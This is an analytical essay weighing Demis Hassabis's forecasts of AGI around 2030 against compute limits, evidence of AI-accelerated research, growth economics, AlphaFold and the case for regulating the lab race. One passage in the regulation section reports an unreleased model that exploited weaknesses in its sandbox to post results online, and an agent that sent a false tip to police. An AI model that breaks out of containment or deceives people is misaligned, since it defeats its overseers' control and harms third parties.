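Labs have improved their models partly by using far more computing power. In April, Hassabis called computing power the biggest bottleneck, according to The Paper (2026), a Shanghai news site, so he evidently considers it essential. He has not publicly explained how much more computing power AGI would need, or why the supply should last until AGI arrives.

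*Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (Epoch AI, August 2024) is the best-known attempt to estimate how long the growth could continue. The computation used in the largest training runs was then growing about fourfold each year. Epoch AI concluded that by 2030 a company could probably train a model with 2 × 10²⁹ operations, roughly 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 needed. The estimate is more than two years old but still useful because it identifies the physical limits.

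Electricity and chips were the tightest of these limits. A run of that size would need several gigawatts, the output of several large nuclear reactors, and power stations and transmission lines take years to build. Chip production depends on a few specialised factories and on advanced packaging, which joins processors to their memory. Training data was a less certain limit. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that worries about data running out were partly justified, but that labs could still get more from the data and designs they had, and could perhaps generate useful data artificially. The last limit was delay, because each training step has to pass through a model's layers in order, so beyond a certain point extra chips do not make a run faster.

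Money may limit the growth of AI training before electricity does. In a separate 2024 analysis, Epoch AI found that the cost of training the most expensive models had been rising about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, if the most expensive run costs $1 billion in 2026, its equivalent in 2030 would cost $33 billion. A company can pay that only if its revenue grows almost as quickly or investors remain confident in it. Investors were still confident in late 2026, when Anthropic completed what Newsroom America called a "blockbuster" stock market flotation.

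Besides training models, labs also need the chips to serve customers, run experiments and, increasingly, power their own research agents. Udinmwen reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 of computing a day on coding agents. At that rate, one person would use nearly $6 million of computing over 250 working days. As agents become more useful, they will compete with training runs for the same machines.

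Spending on computing power cannot grow several-fold a year for long because the economy is not large enough to support it, so growth in computing power will probably slow in the early 2030s. Benjamin Todd argued in March 2025 that, as a result, either AI would reach a transformative level by around 2030 or progress would slow considerably. If he is right, it makes sense to think AGI is especially likely in the next few years, but the wait could be much longer if it has not come by about 2032.

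A fall in AI share prices, a war affecting Taiwan's chip factories or a government limit on large training runs could also slow growth before 2030. Hassabis's date seems to assume that none of them will.

### AI speeds up AI research

Good research agents could make up for slower growth in computing power. Better AI would help researchers build still better AI, in a loop called recursive self-improvement. Whether the loop accelerates or fades depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

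Suppose that AI does all the research and that an AI twice as capable does research twice as fast. The first doubling of capability takes a year. What happens next depends on how much capability each doubling of total research effort brings:

| Each doubling of research effort brings | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two doublings of capability | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months | 31 months |
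| One doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 4 years |
| Half a doubling | 12 months | 2 years | 4 years | 8 years | 15 years |

In the top row, the next doubling of capability needs 1.4 times as much research as the last, but the improved AI works twice as fast, so the doubling takes less time. In the bottom row, the next doubling needs four times as much research, so it takes twice as long even at that speed. Every row starts from the same point, so a lab that had observed only the first doubling could not tell which row it was in.

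#### The evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks studying internal test results, data on computing and staff, and surveys. It also interviewed about 15 employees. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR found that progress on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice the earlier pace on well-specified tasks, and it tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

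METR ruled out faster growth in training computation as the explanation, but other doubts remain. Different methods gave estimates of the acceleration between 1.1 and 2.9. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the acceleration fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other labs. Anthropic's earlier progress was relatively slow, which makes the later period look faster, and its models may have become overfitted to the tests. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of the conclusion on trust.

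If the figure of two is right, researchers' own work must have sped up by much more. Cotra (2026) works this out in stages in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes from computing power and better algorithms. Suppose each used to contribute one unit a year. If computing power still contributes one, algorithms have to contribute three, triple their earlier rate, to double the total from two units to four. Cotra allows for a range of two to three.

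Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally and that progress grows with the square root of labour when computing power for experiments is unchanged. Doubling the rate of algorithmic progress would then take four times the labour, and tripling it would take nine times. Because the easy ideas are found first, tripling it today would take more, perhaps ten times the labour. Each researcher would then have to do the equivalent of ten days' work every day.

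Anthropic's staff gave estimates as high as 12 in informal polls, which seems to support Cotra's result, but METR gave the polls little weight because people had answered without much thought. A controlled experiment at METR also gives good reason for caution. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker and colleagues chose at random whether 16 programmers could use AI on each of 246 tasks. The programmers took 19% longer with AI, yet they believed it had made them 20% faster. Today's agents are much better than the tools in that experiment, but it shows how badly people can judge their own productivity.

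OpenAI gives a similar account but draws a more cautious conclusion. Its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments, but OpenAI expected overall progress to grow more slowly than these measures because research has many potential bottlenecks. People still chose the priorities and judged which results to pursue.

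#### Waiting for experiments

Computing power is the most serious of those bottlenecks. Suppose half of a project's time is human work and half is waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes the human work ten times faster, the project takes 55% as long as before, which makes it only 1.8 times as fast. Even if the human work took no time, the project would be only twice as fast. In Cotra's more optimistic model, ten times the labour makes algorithmic progress 3.2 times as fast, and there is no upper limit, because better researchers can get more out of the same chips by choosing smaller or more informative experiments.

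The truth probably lies between these models. Researchers can often test an idea on a small AI model first, but some ideas work only at large scale, and testing those means paying for a large run. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This lends some support to Hassabis's forecast, but a year is much shorter than the time left until 2030, and his own remark in April suggests that Google DeepMind was already short of chips.

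Some observers draw much stronger conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but accepts that the estimates could be wrong. Cotra also thinks Anthropic has crossed its safety policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which requires AI to have plausibly doubled the pace of progress. In November Anthropic said only that it might cross that threshold soon. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed an early-warning threshold in July. If AI systems took over research entirely in 2027 and new ideas stayed easy enough to find, AGI could arrive even before Hassabis's revised date of 2028 or 2029.

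But the speedup so far is in well-specified work. METR found that AI systems had not yet carried out major, high-impact parts of model training by themselves. Continual learning needs a new idea of the kind that Hassabis thinks machines still struggle to produce, and faster coding helps only once somebody has an idea worth testing. Agents can speed up the search by letting researchers try many more ideas. They could speed it up much more if they learned to judge which ideas are promising, but METR's researchers found no sign of such judgment in the evaluations the models designed for them.

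## The claim that AGI will outdo the Industrial Revolution

Hassabis expects AGI to bring fast and enormous change, but it could arrive around 2030 and still change most people's lives slowly. His phrase "the foothills of the singularity" is a weaker claim than it seems. He also compares AGI with the Industrial Revolution, saying it will have ten times the impact at ten times the speed. If he means income, that implies growth far faster than any large economy has ever achieved.

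### What "singularity" means

The idea goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965 he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

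His argument has a gap, because improvement can continue forever without being explosive. If the first redesign makes a machine 50% more capable, the second 25%, the third 12.5% and so on, the machine keeps improving but never becomes two and a half times as capable as the original.

*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) popularized the name "singularity" for this runaway. Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, compared the change to the rise of human life on Earth and thought people could no more foresee what followed than animals could have foreseen human history. Without superhuman intelligence, he expected only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He also said a superhuman machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits. Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence appeared before 2005 or after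 2030, so Hassabis's date for AGI falls at the end of that period.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who works at Google, uses "singularity" differently, to mean people merging with AI. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he expects this to happen around 2045, when nanotechnology will connect people's brains to artificial neurons in the cloud. He bases the date on the falling price of computing. By his figures, a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as it did in 2005, a doubling roughly every 16 months. He stresses that exponential growth never becomes infinite, and that "singularity" is a metaphor for a change too radical for people to comprehend with their present intelligence. He has long predicted human-level AI for 2029, so he places the singularity about 16 years after something like AGI.

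Hassabis uses "singularity" to mean the era around AGI's arrival, so he does not separate the two. A few months before the Stanford talk, he told Bloomberg that the word was another way of expressing the arrival of full AGI, according to Digital Today's *Google DeepMind CEO says world at start of singularity, renews AGI vision*. These definitions differ slightly, but neither requires runaway improvement, a merger with machines or an unpredictable future. If AGI arrived in 2030 and then improved slowly under human control for decades, Hassabis could still say he had been right about the singularity.

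He expects AI to help improve itself, and his July essay calls for safeguards on "recursively self-improving systems", but he doesn't make self-improvement part of the definition. He also hopes AGI will be the ultimate tool for science, a role close to one Vinge thought a superhuman machine could never fill. By borrowing the word, he risks listeners taking it in its older sense, especially when he also speaks of a "species-level transition" with "little margin for error", as The Stanford Daily reported.

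Other lab leaders use "singularity" just as loosely. Sam Altman said in July 2026 that "we are now, like, in the singularity", and Elon Musk said much the same, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). Axios pointed out in August that people still chose the research goals, checked the results and ran the data centres, so the singularity had not begun in Good's or Vinge's sense. By December, Altman was saying that humanity was only on the eve of it.

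### Ten times the impact, ten times faster

McDowell's transcript shows that Hassabis meant a decade instead of a century when he said "10 times faster." He did not define "impact," so the size of the claim depends on how one interprets ten times the impact.

If income per head doubles in a century, it grows by 100%. Ten times that growth is 1,000%, which would make people 11 times as rich. To get there in a decade, income would have to grow by 27% a year. Economists often measure growth in logarithms instead, which amounts to counting doublings. By that measure, ten times the growth is ten doublings, so income would double every year and be 1,024 times as high after a decade.

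Britain grew more slowly than this during the Industrial Revolution. Broadberry (2022), in *British Economic Growth and Development*, puts growth in GDP per head at 0.44% a year from the 1750s to the 1800s and 0.74% from then to the 1850s, a total rise of 80% over the century. Total output grew about fivefold, mostly because the population nearly tripled. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*, finds that output per worker rose by 64% between 1770 and 1860.

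| Starting point | Growth in the original period | Ten times the gain, in a tenth of the time | Ten times the growth in logarithms, in a tenth of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 2-fold in 100 years | 11-fold, or 27% a year | 1,024-fold, or 100% a year |
| GDP per head (Broadberry) | 1.8-fold in 100 years | 9-fold, or 25% a year | About 360-fold, or 80% a year |
| Output per worker (Crafts) | 1.64-fold in 90 years | 7.4-fold, or 25% a year | About 140-fold, or 73% a year |

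On the logarithmic reading, AGI would repeat Britain's century of growth every year for ten years. Hassabis probably did not mean that, since few people think in logarithms when they say "ten times the impact". The simpler reading, a ninefold rise in income over a decade, fits his words better. His "hundred X" is consistent with both readings, because ten times as much change in a tenth of the time is a hundred times as much change per year.

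Hassabis may not have meant income, since his examples were mostly about disease, energy and work. But at Stanford he also used the comparison with the Industrial Revolution to answer economists who ask where AI is showing up in GDP. Applied to GDP, the comparison would mean growth of about 25% a year for ten years.

The Stanford Daily reported a weaker version of the claim, in which the technology is advancing about ten times faster than the Industrial Revolution. If AGI brought the same gain as the Industrial Revolution in a decade, income per person would grow by 6% a year. South Korea and China both grew at least that fast for long periods, though such growth would be remarkable for a rich country.

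The size of the claim also depends on when the Industrial Revolution is taken to end. Crafts (2021), in *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution*, describes a gradual acceleration instead of a sudden take-off, and most of the benefits came after 1850. Broadberry's growth rates imply that by 2018 British income per head was about 13 times its level in the 1750s. If all of that growth counts as the impact of the Industrial Revolution, AGI would have to make people more than 120 times as rich to fulfil Hassabis's claim. His use of "century" suggests he had the shorter period in mind.

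GDP would also miss some of what Hassabis cares about. The AlphaFold database is free, so GDP does not directly record its value to biologists. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests tracking physical expansion, such as factories and infrastructure, because the arrival of many new products would make GDP ambiguous. These are good reasons to look at other measures, but he would have to choose one before anyone could check a claim of "ten times".

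### Why growth might explode

Hassabis has not explained where growth of 25% a year would come from, but economists have built models in which such growth is possible. Today a company can buy more machines, but each extra machine adds less output than the last unless there are more people to run it. AGI would remove this limit if companies could also buy chips and robots to do the work of people. Doubling both the machines and these artificial workers would then double output, even if the population did not grow.

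Research adds a second feedback loop, in which a richer economy can run more AI researchers, whose ideas make the economy richer still, so the growth rate itself rises. Suppose the first doubling of output takes 20 years and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. Output would then double infinitely many times within 40 years, reaching what mathematicians call a singularity. A real economy would run short of energy or materials first, so the example illustrates how growth could accelerate but can't be used to estimate how far.

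Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, list works since 2020 that describe this possibility. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI would speed up the design of robots, and that once robots could do most of the work of building more robots and factories, industry could expand without more human labour. This expansion would start fairly gradually because people would still have to help build the first capable robots.

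New ideas tend to get harder to find, so the research loop cannot keep growth going with a fixed number of researchers, human or machine. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that more efficient AI solves this problem the way population growth once did, because the same chips can run more researchers. But if some essential research tasks still need people, growth slows as people become the limiting factor.

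### The bottleneck argument

Jones and Tonetti, economists at Stanford's business school, think such limits will hold growth back for a long time. They model every task as essential, so an economy cannot make up for a shortage of one by doing more of another. A restaurant with a thousand robot cooks and one waiter can serve only as many tables as the waiter can. They call the slowest tasks "weak links".

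How tightly weak links bind depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one task can stand in for another. Jones and Tonetti set it well below 1. If it is 0.5, their formula simplifies to:

total output = 1 / (a/A + h/H)

Here a and h are the shares of tasks that machines and people do, and A and H are the factors by which the output of those tasks has grown. Software makes up about 2% of the American economy. If A became infinite for that 2% and nothing else changed, total output would rise to 1/0.98 times its current level, so unlimited free software would make the country only about 2% richer.

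The same formula gives a result closer to Hassabis's number when machines do more. Suppose people once did everything, and AI then takes over two-thirds of all tasks and can do them without limit. If the displaced workers did nothing else, output would triple. If they all moved to the remaining third, they would also triple the output of those tasks, and total output would rise ninefold, as much as his comparison implies for British incomes. Bottlenecks therefore don't rule out his number, but reaching it would require machines to take over most of the economy within a decade, at practically unlimited scale, while tens of millions of people successfully changed jobs.

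Jones and Tonetti tested their idea on American history. They estimate that if businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, the private sector would have lost 87% of its growth in total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. Better machines helped mainly because they took over more tasks. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks businesses had automated and when, a step they call "heroic measurement", and they warn that their numbers may change.

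In their simulations of the future, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the pattern of the past. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth accelerates until income becomes infinite in the model, but only around 2060, 30 years after Hassabis's date for AGI.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks weak links are the main reason the two groups disagree. They differ on how fast automation will advance. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, objects that Jones's fastest scenario has growth of just 13% by 2040, and predicts at least 30%, expecting automation to come sooner than Jones is willing to imagine. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites work by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

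If Hassabis is right about AGI, the gradual automation in these simulations is probably too slow. A system with all the brain's cognitive abilities would make every purely mental task automatable at about the same time. The weak links would then be physical work and jobs that customers or the law reserve for people. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) suggests that checking the machines' work would be another. If AI does 99% of the work and people must do the other 1% by verifying it, their speed limits how fast the whole job gets done. This argument is persuasive for medicine and bridge design, but less so for work that another program can check, such as code.

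Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that the dangers of powerful AI could arrive before most of its benefits. Most of the benefits come only after machines have taken over nearly all the weak links, but an attacker needs to break only one.

### What economists expect and what the data show

The most cited sceptical estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, who calculated in 2024 that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the following decade. He multiplied the share of work that AI would affect by the average cost saving. If AI cut the cost of 5% of all work by 15%, for example, the economy would gain 0.75% over the whole ten years. Jones and Tonetti report that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his inputs and got 0.7 points a year.

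Both estimates depend on which tasks AI can do, and agents can now do many that the chatbots of 2024 could not. Acemoglu also did not intend his figure to describe AGI. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) notes that he deliberately limited his forecast to ten years and was sceptical of longer forecasts about AI's effect on research.

Economists have since become more willing to consider rapid progress, though few expect a break with the past. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, they gave a 14% chance to a scenario of exceptionally rapid progress by 2030. In that case, they would expect growth of 3.5% a year by 2050, compared with 2.4% in 2025, according to Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026). Growth of 3.5% a year compounds to 41% over a decade, whereas Hassabis's comparison implies about 800%.

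In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a reason to expect slow change even if the technology improves quickly. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing useful products and adopting those products. Adoption depends on how quickly people, companies and laws can change. Electricity is one of their examples. Factory owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with one large electric motor, and much more decades later, when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the whole factory.

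Hassabis used the same example for the opposite purpose in his July essay, where he wrote that AGI was more like electricity or fire than like the internet. If so, the histories of electricity and steam should worry him. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but Crafts estimates that steam added only about 0.01 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth before 1800. Steam's largest effect came almost 100 years after the patent, because early engines burned too much coal to be worth using in most places.

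The history of steam also supports Hassabis on one point. The steam engine had barely affected growth figures by 1800, but an economist who dismissed it for that reason would have been badly wrong. Weak growth today is therefore poor evidence about AI's eventual importance. It is better evidence about the speed of AI's impact, which is half of his claim.

AGI might spread faster than earlier machines because it could do some of the adapting itself. Factory owners had to learn how to use electricity, but a capable agent could learn how a company works, or people could start new companies around agents and let these replace the old ones. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest where AI is a tool that existing organisations must learn to use, and in hospitals and courts, where mistakes can do serious harm. It is weaker for online businesses that need few staff and no permission to operate.

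The data for 2026 show early effects on some young workers but no general upheaval. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. *Generative AI* (Banque de France, October 2026) reported that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. Companies may be hiring fewer beginners while keeping experienced staff. If so, they will eventually run short of experienced people, unless AI can replace those too.

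AI's effect is even less visible in profits. In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on their operating profit stayed flat at 37%, while the models improved enormously. Narayanan and Kapoor would predict this lag. However, the figure only counts companies that report an effect, so it would stay the same if those companies were gaining much more than before.

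### AlphaFold and Isomorphic Labs

Hassabis expects people to feel the benefits of AI first in their health, as The Paper reported in October. His best evidence is AlphaFold. Laboratories had been working out about 3,000 protein structures a year, and at that pace the rest of the known proteins would have taken more than 60,000 years. AlphaFold predicted structures for nearly all of them within a couple of years.

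This comparison somewhat overstates AlphaFold's achievement. Its predictions are less certain for some parts of a protein than for others, so the database gives a confidence level for each part. Laboratories had also concentrated on proteins they had reasons to study, and AlphaFold was trained on their results. Even so, few technologies have sped up a difficult scientific task so much.

AlphaFold's effect on medicine is harder to measure. Hassabis said it has three million users who use it "pretty much every day", which is very unlikely to be true of all of them. The user figure is his own count, and it doesn't show how many discoveries or treatments AlphaFold has led to or will lead to.

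Finding a protein's shape is only an early step towards a drug. Chemists then have to find a molecule that acts on the protein, reaches the right part of the body and does no serious harm, and doctors have to test it in patients. If finding the shape took two of the 12 years needed to develop a drug, getting it instantly would still leave ten. AlphaFold is an example of how AI can transform one task and leave the weak links in place.

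Isomorphic Labs exists to speed up the later steps. In February 2026 it said its new system was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 at predicting how a protein and a small molecule fit together in the hardest cases. Hassabis told Semafor the aim was to cure "hundreds of diseases". At Stanford he said he hoped to shorten drug discovery from years to months or even weeks, and to cut its cost from billions of dollars to tens of millions or less.

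The company is still far from showing that it can do this. In October, according to The Paper, several of its candidate drugs for cancer and immune diseases were in the studies required before human trials. The company planned to submit its first trial application and begin testing in people by the end of 2026. That is reasonable progress for a company founded in 2021, but it had no results from patients, and nobody could yet say whether its drugs worked better than those chemists find by older methods.

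Human trials usually take six years or more, so a drug that entered them at the end of 2026 would probably reach patients after Hassabis's date for AGI. More intelligence could shorten some of that time by helping researchers choose better drugs and design better trials. But a trial that tests whether a cancer returns within five years generally has to follow patients for that long.

Failed drugs account for much of the cost of developing new ones. Suppose it takes $200 million to put one drug through trials and one in ten succeeds. Each success then costs $2 billion. If AI raised the success rate to one in two, the cost would fall to $400 million. That would be a huge achievement and would make it worthwhile to develop drugs for many more diseases, but it is still far above Hassabis's goal of tens of millions, even if discovering the drugs cost nothing. Reaching that goal would also require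 regulators to accept smaller trials, or computer simulations in place of some trials.

### What would stay scarce

Hassabis's hopes go well beyond medicine. He wrote in July that resources might stop limiting human progress, and at Stanford he spoke of using the solar system's resources within 10, 20 or 30 years. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Google’s Nobel-winning AI leader sees a ‘renaissance’ ahead*, reported that Hassabis expected a difficult transition of 10 to 15 years first. Hassabis thinks a world no longer limited by resources would be "non-zero-sum" for the first time in history and would therefore need a new economic system.

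Hassabis is mistaken to describe today's economy as zero-sum. In a zero-sum economy, one person can gain only what another loses. But both sides normally gain from a sale, and Britain's long rise in income would have been impossible if they did not. AGI could make such gains much larger, but they already exist.

Scarcity would also end for some goods long before others. Cheap AI should first lower the price of things made mostly by mental work, such as software, tutoring, design and legal advice. Capable robots could do the same for building and cleaning. Energy, metals and chips would stay scarce as long as demand exceeded supply, and AI itself would add to the demand for all three.

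Some goods are scarce by nature. Nobody can create more land in the centre of London, and a place at Stanford is valuable partly because most applicants don't get one. If everyone becomes nine times as rich, they can bid nine times as much for the same houses. A particular person's attention is also scarce, and so is political power, because one group can gain it only if another loses it.

At Stanford, Levin reminded Hassabis of an essay in which the economist John Maynard Keynes had tried to imagine such a future. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), Keynes predicted that living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times as high in a hundred years, and that people might work 15 hours a week. He was right about income, as Broadberry's figures imply that British GDP per head in 2018 was about 4.6 times its 1929 level. But most people with full-time jobs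 still work more than twice as long as he expected.

Keynes had foreseen part of the difficulty. He distinguished needs that people feel regardless of what others have from the desire to be superior to others, which he thought might be insatiable. People also came to want things that did not exist in 1930, including many of the medicines that now keep them alive. A ninefold rise in income would probably also make people far more comfortable and still leave them plenty to compete for.

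A new Keynes would have to explain how people would get an income if nobody needed their work, a question Keynes himself largely avoided. Suppose wages are 60% of national income today, and AGI makes the economy nine times as large but cuts their share to 10%. Total wages would still rise by half, while income from property would rise about twentyfold. If labour's share fell below about 6.7%, total wages would be lower than they are today.

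A fall of that size is conceivable because people would be competing with machines that can do their jobs. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* describes a model in which wages approach the cost of the computing power needed to replace a worker's skills, and so fall as computing gets cheaper. The economists quoted by Marginal Revolution expected the richest tenth of Americans to own 80% of the country's wealth by 2050 if progress is very rapid, which would be the highest share since 1939. Hassabis insists that the benefits must reach everyone, but he has not said whether this should happen through taxes, public ownership or something else.

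The Industrial Revolution is a more hopeful precedent than its reputation suggests. Using newer data and a more suitable price index, Crafts finds that labour's share of British income rose between 1800 and 1860, to 60%, whereas an influential estimate by the historian Robert Allen had it falling from 56% to 44%. Workers had to wait for much of the benefit, though. Between 1770 and 1840, output per worker rose 44%, but the buying power of earnings rose only 27%.

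Those averages don't show that the machines ruined some workers. Mechanical spinning made yarn cheap, and the number of British handloom weavers rose from 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820. By 1850 the power loom had reduced it to 43,000. Their pay fell from a peak of 276 pence a week in 1805 to 75 by 1830, the same as in 1770. That fall took 25 years, long enough for many weavers' children to learn another trade, but at ten times the speed it would take two and a half years.

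## The race between AI labs and the case for regulation

If AGI transforms society within a decade, governments will have little time to correct mistakes, and Hassabis thinks competition is making mistakes more likely. At Stanford he argued that AI can do harm as well as good, that companies and countries are racing to build it, and that whoever takes more care falls behind, so governments must step in.

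### Why the race worries him

In McDowell's transcript, Hassabis calls AI a "dual purpose technology". A model that finds flaws in software can help engineers repair them or help criminals break in. In July, Hassabis wrote that frontier models already posed cybersecurity challenges and that biological and nuclear risks might soon follow.

Some of the year's incidents involved models that nobody had asked to do harm. Kahn's *A FINRA for AI?* (2026) described an unreleased OpenAI model working in a sandbox, an environment meant to cut it off from the internet. It had been told to post its results on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding and exploiting weaknesses in the sandbox, then posted its results. Aristegui Noticias' *Google DeepMind pide estándares internacionales para el desarrollo y uso seguro* (2026) listed other cases, including an agent that sent a false tip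 to the police during an automated test.

Hassabis told a summit in Dublin on 14 October that such incidents were "early warning shots", as The News International's *AI agent hacks are 'early warning shots'* (2026) reported. He thought that current systems were too weak to cause major damage, but that bigger incidents could come within a year or two if security didn't improve. The incidents so far show that agents can get past barriers their developers expected to hold, but not how likely a catastrophe is.

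Hassabis thinks the race leaves too little time to fix such weaknesses. He said at Stanford that competition was "pretty life or death" for the companies and that progress was outpacing anyone's understanding of the technology.

Mistrust helped start the race between companies. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI the next year, partly because he worried about Google controlling extremely powerful AI, according to Kahn. Former OpenAI employees later founded Anthropic, partly because they wanted a lab more focused on safety. Each founder could believe the world would be safer if their own lab led, but each new lab gave the others another reason to hurry.

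A lead in this race doesn't last long. Hassabis told his Stanford audience that everyone gets access to roughly what the frontier labs have after only a few months. He meant this as good news for students and entrepreneurs, but dangerous abilities can spread as quickly. In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, he said that within 18 months open-source models beyond any government's control could have today's cyber abilities, along with far more serious biological and nuclear ones. Three days after he published his July essay, the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, which Kahn called almost equal to the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

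### The prisoners' dilemma in numbers

Payoffs make Hassabis's comparison with a prisoners' dilemma clearer. Suppose two labs each choose between testing a model carefully and rushing it out. The invented numbers below measure how good each outcome is for a lab, including its profits and its share of any harm.

| | Lab B is careful | Lab B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A is careful** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
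| **Lab A rushes** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful and 4 by rushing. If B rushes, A gets 0 by being careful and 1 by rushing. Either way, A gets one more point by rushing, and the same is true for B. Both therefore rush and get 1 each, although they would have had 3 each if both had been careful.

Now suppose a regulator imposes a penalty of 2 on any lab that rushes:

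| | Lab B is careful | Lab B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A is careful** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 2 |
| **Lab A rushes** | A gets 2, B gets 0 | A gets −1, B gets −1 |

Care is now each lab's best choice, whatever the other lab does. Both labs get 3, and neither incurs the penalty. They are better off than they were without a regulator, so a lab leader can sincerely ask the government to regulate his own company.

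Any penalty above 1 point would work, since that is all a lab gains by rushing. But a lab will discount a penalty it might escape, so good inspectors matter as much as heavy penalties. If the regulator catches only half of all rushed releases, a penalty of 2 points takes away an average of 1 point, and the labs no longer have a reason to prefer care.

A purely voluntary scheme doesn't change the payoffs in the first table. A lab can agree to the tests, drop out when they become inconvenient, and still get 4 if its rival is careful.

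Labs release models repeatedly, which can give them a reason to be careful. Suppose each lab is careful until the other rushes, and then always rushes. A lab that rushes first gains one point now but loses two in every later round. If each round has a probability *p* of being followed by another, the expected loss is 2*p*/(1 − *p*), which is at least 1 when *p* is at least one third. Labs can therefore stay careful voluntarily if they expect the contest to continue. Hassabis's forecast makes this less likely, since a lab that thinks its next model will win the race has little reason to consider later rounds.

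The penalty also has to apply to every serious competitor. If it applies only to A, A will be careful, B will rush, and A will get 0 instead of the 1 it had when both rushed. American opponents of regulation often make this argument about China. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on technology, blamed Kimi K3's success partly on America "tying itself in knots" by pushing for government approval of models.

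Other critics dispute the payoffs. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said in September that the prospect of AI destroying humanity "is not grounded on science", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). If he is right that the dangers are small, two rushing labs might do better than two careful ones because useful products would arrive sooner. The labs would then face no dilemma, and a penalty would only slow them down. The case for regulation therefore depends on evidence of danger as well as evidence of a race.

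### A laboratory like CERN

Hassabis would have preferred a shared laboratory like CERN, where scientists could have taken their time because they would have had no rival to overtake them. He was willing to accept a delay of perhaps ten years, which would have moved his forecast for AGI from around 2030 to around 2040.

His hope that specialised tools would provide many of the benefits in the meantime is plausible for some sciences, but hard to reconcile with his enthusiasm for AGI. If specialised tools could cure most diseases, the world would lose little by waiting until 2040 for AGI. If they couldn't, many more people might die during a ten-year delay, and he would have to show that the extra safety justified it.

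CERN also had advantages that an AGI laboratory would have lacked. European governments founded it in 1954 to do physics that was too expensive for most countries alone and that no company could sell. AI research in 2010 was cheap enough that DeepMind could start with a couple of million dollars. By the time the research needed billions, chatbots had made it valuable enough for companies to raise the money themselves. Governments therefore never had the same reason to pool their resources for AI as they'd had for physics.

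A shared laboratory would have had its own dangers. Its managers would have held enormous power, and no competitor could have exposed their mistakes. The member governments would also have needed to agree on who could use the finished system, including for military purposes. Creating such a laboratory now would be even harder, because the United States and China would both have to join and the existing companies would have to give up their lead.

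### The standards body

On 14 July, Hassabis published a plan for the United States to create a standards body that would test frontier models before release. Axios reported that he had spent months beforehand briefing the Trump administration, other lab leaders and European officials. He told Axios that he wanted the body running "before year-end".

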